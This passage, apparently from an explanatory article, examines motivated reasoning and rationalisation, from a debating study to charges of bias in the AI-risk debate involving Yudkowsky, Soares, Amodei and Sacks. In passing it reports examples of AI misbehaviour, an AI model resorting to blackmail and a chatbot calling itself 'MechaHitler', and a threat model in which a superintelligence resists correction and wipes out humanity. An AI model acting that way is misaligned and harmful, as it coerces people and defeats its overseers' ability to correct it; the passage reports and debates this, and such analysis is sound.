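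An hour of opposing arguments didn't close the gap in factual beliefs either, which was 5.1 points after the debate. The gap in confidence went from 6.9 to 7.9 points at the online tournaments, the only ones that measured confidence both before and after. Neither the change in factual beliefs nor the change in confidence was statistically significant, though the study could have missed a modest change. The debaters had been listening, since those online could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side afterwards, up from 2.8. The next day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debate.

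Among debaters with more than the median years of experience, the gap in factual beliefs was less than half as large as among the others, but the gap in confidence was similar. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The judges, who were also experienced debaters, predicted the effect fairly well and overestimated it for factual beliefs. People who can predict this bias in others may therefore still have it.

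Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. They infer that debaters did not correct for it, either because they saw no need to or because they preferred to believe in their side.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that human reasoning developed to persuade others, which would make such results unsurprising. On this theory, people are biased towards producing arguments for their own side and persuade themselves as a by-product. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers propose instead that people deceive themselves because it makes them more convincing, by removing nervous tics and other signs that they don't believe what they are saying.

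The debating study's results can't show which of the two theories is right. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the evidence for this was weak. *Persuasion and Self Persuasion* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which raising people's confidence in their own performance made them more persuasive.

Mercier and Sperber's theory gives gRR some support, since people whose reasoning developed for persuasion would probably start from a conclusion and look for reasons. But that doesn't mean they will reach accurate conclusions that way when nobody is arguing back. The experiments also raise a problem for Yudkowsky's honest manager, who chooses Snodgrass fairly and then spends months arguing for him. If 15 minutes of preparation can shift a debater's beliefs, the manager may soon be more confident in Snodgrass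 than the checklist justified. The study lasted two days at each tournament, so it can't show whether the effect would grow over a campaign.

### From private warning to public norm

Some LessWrong writers turned Yudkowsky's warning about private thought into a standard for how a community should argue. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis worried about a community that tells newcomers to speak the truth whatever the consequences, while its experienced members leave out facts that would get them punished. Sincere newcomers who trust the slogan will be misled about the facts and confused when people resist their own reports.

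In Davis's model of the Green city, truth-seekers scored well only because they chose different Blue facts to mention. If they all choose the same one, perhaps because it is the safest, nobody mentions the other two and the score falls from 3.03 to 2.81. Davis distrusted his assumptions partly because he might have unknowingly chosen them to reach the conclusion he wanted, which would be the fault he was criticising.

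One commenter followed Davis's suggestion that people reveal their reporting rules by disclosing a habit of avoiding mainstream political issues online unless they were especially relevant or personally important. The commenter added that topics become sensitive over time, and that announcing one won't discuss a topic may be most dangerous just as the topic becomes sensitive. About a year later, the same commenter admitted to having planned to post some controversial opinions but never doing so.

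In 2020 Davis discussed methods of persuasion that work equally well for true and false claims, which LessWrong writers call symmetric weapons. He based his example on research by Derek Powell, Kara Weisman and Ellen Markman, who used surveys to model how people's beliefs about vaccination depend on one another. Davis made up a simpler model in which a parent's willingness to vaccinate is 0.7 times their belief that the vaccine is safe plus 0.3 times their belief that measles is dangerous. A health authority can afford one of two campaigns. The first would raise belief in safety by 0.1, which would raise willingness by 0.07. The second would raise belief in the danger of measles by 0.3, which would raise willingness by 0.09, so it is the better choice.

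The calculation does not depend on whether the vaccine is safe. Davis pointed out that an advertiser could use the same method to decide whether to tell customers that Coca-Cola tastes good or, falsely, that it isn't bad for them. He did not object to the research, and thought that finding the belief someone's decision depends on is also a good way to resolve a disagreement. The difference is whether the persuader finds out if the product is safe before deciding what to argue.

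In *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, Rob Bensinger (2023) lists ten guidelines for discussion. As part of the first, he asks people to try not to win arguments with methods that "work similarly well whether you're right or wrong". LessWrong's guide for new users, posted three months later, links to his list. In another guideline, which is more relevant to the Snodgrass leaflet, he asks people to avoid statements that they expect to make the average reader's beliefs less accurate, or at least to say that they are worried about this. A leaflet could break this guideline even if all 15 of its answers were true.

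Symmetry is a matter of degree, however, since a convincing one-sided case is usually harder to make for a false claim, as dkl9 pointed out. Bensinger also advised against treating arguments as soldiers at all, but a later reviewer on LessWrong disagreed, saying it is healthy for two people to take opposite sides of a debate. This view fits what Yudkowsky said about courts. A method that would be unfair if only one speaker used it may help an audience if an equally capable opponent uses it too.

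Davis accepted most of Bensinger's list but doubted that such guidelines would work better than ordinary debate. He feared they could do worse if cooperative habits let through errors that an opponent would have had reason to attack. He also observed that rationalisation is a flaw only for someone trying to improve a conclusion, and is "not irrational; it's just dishonest" for someone whose real aim is to persuade others.

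### Whether persistent disagreement is a sign of dishonesty

By January 2026, Davis had extended this charge to most long-running disputes. He began with a disagreement that ends almost immediately. Two people are waiting for a bus that comes every half-hour. One doesn't know when it will arrive, and the other has just read on a timetable that it is due in six minutes. As soon as the second mentions the timetable, the first adopts the same estimate, and neither notices that they disagreed.

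Davis believes that honest reasoners should settle other questions in the same way. He relies on Aumann's agreement theorem, by which two Bayesians with the same prior probabilities must agree if their current estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Yet real disagreements persist, and people can usually predict which side each person will take. Davis infers that at least one party is behaving as if they had some goal other than the truth. He thinks ordinary bias is enough to explain this, without conscious lying.

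He illustrated a practical lesson with two imaginary observers looking at grey objects. Jade mistakes 20% of them for green, and Ruby mistakes 20% for red. If each politely accepts the other's judgements, both will wrongly believe that 20% are green and 20% are red. They would do better to keep arguing and compare the objects with a colour chart.

A commenter objected that Aumann's theorem describes where ideal reasoners end up but doesn't show that they can get there efficiently. The commenter knew of only one paper arguing that they can, and calculated that its method would take 236,864 subroutine calls for an even chance of bringing two people within 50 percentile points of each other. Other commenters said that honest people may still disagree because they have different priors, have different ideas of what counts as evidence, or lack the time to share everything they know. One gave a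 counterexample in which both people at the bus stop are honest, but one wrongly believes the other is a scammer who lies about arrival times.

The general inference fails because people who care only about the truth can still disagree for a long time. The debating study gives some support to a weaker version of Davis's claim, that advocacy causes some lasting disagreements. Before the debates, debaters' factual beliefs leaned by 4.6 points towards whichever side matched their politics. Afterwards the lean was 1.4 points, but most of the gap between debaters assigned to opposite sides remained. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the political lean shrank because many debaters had argued against their own politics, and that disagreement may persist only when people keep trying to persuade.

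Even where Davis is right, his argument shows only that at least one party is biased, not which one. Anyone in a long dispute who applies it only to the other side is using what Yudkowsky called a fully general counterargument.

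## Charges of rationalisation in the debate over AI risk

People debating whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe regularly accuse one another of writing the bottom line first. Some say that those who warn of catastrophe reached that conclusion long ago and now fit every new fact to it. Others say that executives with fortunes at stake were always going to conclude that building AI is justified. Yudkowsky, who believes that an AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone, has also been accused of writing the bottom line first.

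### Charges against those who warn of catastrophe

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods will give AI systems goals very different from human ones, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing those goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on behalf of Mechanize, the AI company they founded. They complained that the chapter containing the book's main argument devotes about 800 words to a dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 to an imaginary AI company, but cites almost no research on real systems.

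Barnett and colleagues' central charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can accommodate any evidence. Chatbots are mostly friendly, but Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence, because companies trained them to sound friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same could be said of anybody. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. They describe the book's method as closer to theology than science, with arguments "employed in service of an eschatological conclusion", meaning one about the end of the world.

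Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpreted their old claims when language models turned out friendlier than expected, or had made those claims vague enough from the start to fit any outcome. The critics think the result is the same either way, but only the first would be rationalisation. The second would be vagueness, which readers can find in the text without knowing how Yudkowsky and Soares came to believe their theory.

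The two sides also disagree about six examples in the book's online appendix, which include an AI model resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the behaviour to expect from AIs with "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues point out that blackmail and antisemitism are human behaviours, and count all six examples against the theory. If both descriptions fit the same facts this easily, neither is precise enough to predict much about what an AI will do.

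When a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the EA Forum, one commenter replied that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so arguments about them have to be logical and a lack of empirical evidence doesn't refute them. Another disputed the essay's main theoretical point, which is about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, or weights, during training. Barnett and colleagues say gradient descent gives developers fine control because it acts on every weight, whereas evolution could act only on genes. The commenter answered that developers influence the weights only through a simple measure of error and a standard update rule, both of which would easily fit into DNA. A third wanted Barnett and colleagues to address a stronger version of the argument for AI risk, in which an AI could be dangerous just because its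 goals differ from humanity's, however human those goals look.

Some replies conceded more. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, also on the EA Forum, accepts that a credible theory of deep learning should make testable predictions about existing systems. Its author is wary of high probabilities of doom because pessimists disagree so much about the reasons for it. Other defenders say that people who expect doom have made many testable predictions, but mostly ones that distinguish them from people who thought general AI was far away or would remain a passive tool. Few would distinguish them from someone who expects the same powerful AI agents but no catastrophe. The optimists' predictions about whether such agents would cause a catastrophe are equally hard to test.

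Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, has made a similar accusation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned against thinking about AI risks in "a quasi-religious way". He thought many people had analysed the risks soberly for years, but that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

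Another criticism is that believers in AI risk put far more work into their case than sceptics do. In *Motivation gaps*, titotal (2024) imagines Emily, a school graduate who reads that AI might cause human extinction and decides to hear the other side. Believers in the risk offer her full-time researchers, polished videos and a prepared answer to every objection, while the sceptics offer hostile articles and a forum full of jeers. Emily concludes that the risk is high, but titotal, a blogger who doubts it, thinks she has made a mistake. Anyone who believes that humanity is in danger has a strong reason to build the best possible case, while most people who don't believe it work on other things. By titotal's estimate, AI safety had about half a billion dollars of funding, and organisations devoted to scepticism about extinction had almost none.

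titotal calls the effort a reasonable response to the belief and doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. But Emily would have found much the same imbalance whether or not the danger was real, so she can infer little from it. Nor does the imbalance show that the side making more effort is wrong. The people who warned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated than those who were unconcerned, and they were right. Some readers objected that people had long lost money and standing by warning about AI, and that critics have motives of their own. titotal admitted to writing partly out of dislike for certain prominent figures, but mainly because debunking strange claims is fun.

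In 2019, critics argued that short timelines, or predictions that AI will soon match human abilities, serve those who announce them, because urgency attracts money and attention. Others replied that many AI researchers had the opposite incentive. They remembered earlier funding collapses and feared that hype would cause another, so distant dates seemed more respectable. One reader said that somebody could write an equally compelling essay to "prove" a bias towards long timelines, or towards either of the main American political parties. Yudkowsky called an argument with this problem a fully general counterargument. Six years later, a participant in the discussion admitted that, whatever their incentives, the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that most others underrated it.

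### Charges against those who build AI

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow down and acknowledged that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), then applied the point about incentives to Amodei himself. Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf argued that society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. His argument works even if Amodei is sincere, because sincere people can also persuade themselves that what is profitable is right.

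Amodei argues in his defence that someone will build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful company can improve the outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes how he reached this view. He trained as a biologist and joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medical research. He soon came to see the risks as serious and wondered whether to work in the field at all. He concluded that the size of the danger depends on how people build the technology.

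He believes Anthropic can also influence its rivals through what he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. On motive, he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

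Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but makes little attempt to argue for it. Readers can check this criticism without knowing anything about Amodei's finances.

Another version of the charge is about selection, and doesn't require anyone to deceive themselves. A company that put profit second might lose the support of investors and suppliers of computing power, and fall behind. People who concluded that building AI was wrong would also leave, or never join. The leaders of the top companies would then all think that building it was justified, much as Snodgrass could always hire one of the 40 managers who honestly preferred him. If so, the public can learn very little from their agreement about whether they are right, though their reasons may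 still be good.

#### "Regulatory capture"

The best-known charge about motive comes from David Sacks, who was President Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. He accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes regulation to suit itself. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that he was already saying in October 2025 that Anthropic used regulatory capture to force "woke AI" on the public. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports Amodei's reply that the California bill his company supported had a threshold to protect startups.

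They had the same argument again in August 2026. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of these rules exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Kahn thinks large restaurant chains probably find regulations easier to follow than small restaurants do, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

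Amodei's November essay proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks again called this regulatory capture. He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

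The proposals are a better test of this charge than Amodei's character. An audit can cost a small company almost as much as a large one, so a universal audit requirement would help Anthropic against small rivals. The waiting period would mainly restrict companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. Sacks's argument about fixed costs becomes much weaker if the final law exempts small developers, as Amodei says many of his earlier proposals did. Without that exemption, the argument holds regardless of Amodei's motives.

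In September Sacks had made a different challenge. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, summed it up as telling AI companies that they don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Amodei answered that only a law can make every company comply. VandeHei and Allen were inclined to believe the companies, because businesses have usually fought limits on competition. But a company in the lead might welcome a limit that keeps it there, so asking for regulation is weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks is somewhat better evidence, because it gave rivals time to catch up and put only Anthropic at a disadvantage.

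### Applying Yudkowsky's standard

Everyone in this dispute has a motive. Barnett and colleagues run an AI company, and their essay opens by complaining that critics say their work will destroy the world. The investor Gavin Baker, who joined Sacks in criticising Amodei, worries that public fear of AI is making business harder for the industry. Anyone can therefore dismiss anyone else by mentioning a motive. To assess a particular case, an accuser has to ask what a biased author would have left out, whether this author left it out, and whether this author could have reached a different conclusion.

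Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the friendliness of chatbots and explain why they give it little weight, whereas a biased author would have left out how well AI systems usually behave. However, their six examples of bad behaviour all support the same conclusion, so a reader should treat that list as filtered evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably give an AI's friendly conversation less weight than an attempt at blackmail, but if misbehaviour counts in favour of their theory, good behaviour has to count at least slightly against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI misbehaves in 30% of tests if the theory is true and in 10% if it is false. One failure then triples the odds in favour of the theory, while one clean test multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so five clean tests more than cancel a failure.

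They could avoid this by saying that tests on weak systems reveal little about superintelligent ones. The book does argue that engineers will have only one chance to get the first dangerous system right, because that system could defeat any attempt to correct it. But then the six failures of weak systems would also reveal little about superintelligent ones.

In a series of posts from 2008, later collected as "Coming of Age", Yudkowsky described how he had defended an early belief that a superintelligence would be good, and how he came to change his mind. This is evidence that he did not start with his present conclusion and then look for arguments to support it. His account is also a warning, since he had found arguments for the earlier belief too. And because he changed his mind before 2008, the change cannot show whether anything AI systems have done since then could change it back.

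Amodei includes some of the ways Anthropic's success might do harm, which a biased author would have left out. He writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that the company has made many mistakes. The gap Mowshowitz noticed is more serious, because the case for building AI depends on the claim that careful choices can make the risks very small.

Amodei's promise to stop implies that he could reach a different conclusion, but he doesn't specify in it what discovery would make him stop. Lawfare quotes him as saying that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". By the same standard, a search for evidence of safety must be able to fail. A six-week delay shows that Anthropic will change its schedule, which is much easier than deciding that it should not build the technology.

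### Whether motive predicts error

Forecasts allow a more direct check, because people with different motives predicted the same events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. If motive were a good guide to error, the heads of AI companies should have made the worst forecasts, since high expectations help them raise money.

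They did err in the direction their interests would suggest, but only a little. Todd found that it would have been reasonable to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18. Independent AI experts expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

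Todd has an interest too. In March 2025 he argued that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so it suits him to find that other people were too cautious. But he also published results that embarrassed him, which an author who merely wanted to look prescient would have left out. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

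Some of those who warn about AI have also tested their own predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely rapid progress to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical forecasts and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At the revised pace, a development forecast for 12 months ahead would take 16 months. Progress was slower than predicted, as critics of short timelines would expect, but Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

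How accurate AI forecasts appear depends on which ones are chosen and how they are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss. By August 2026 it had settled five, four of them as misses. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and predictions by Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A prediction that comes true a few months late is a miss on this scorecard but a small error on Todd's. Executives who attract attention with bold dates will therefore do badly under hit-or-miss scoring, even if they understand the trend better than their critics.

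These forecasts are mostly about how fast AI improves, so they can test the charge about short timelines much better than the charges about doom or safety. On speed, motive helped to predict the direction of people's errors but was a poor guide to their size. A reader in early 2025 who rejected the executives' dates because of their financial interests, and relied instead on superforecasters with no such stake, would usually have been further from the truth than one who took the executives' forecasts and allowed up to three times as long.
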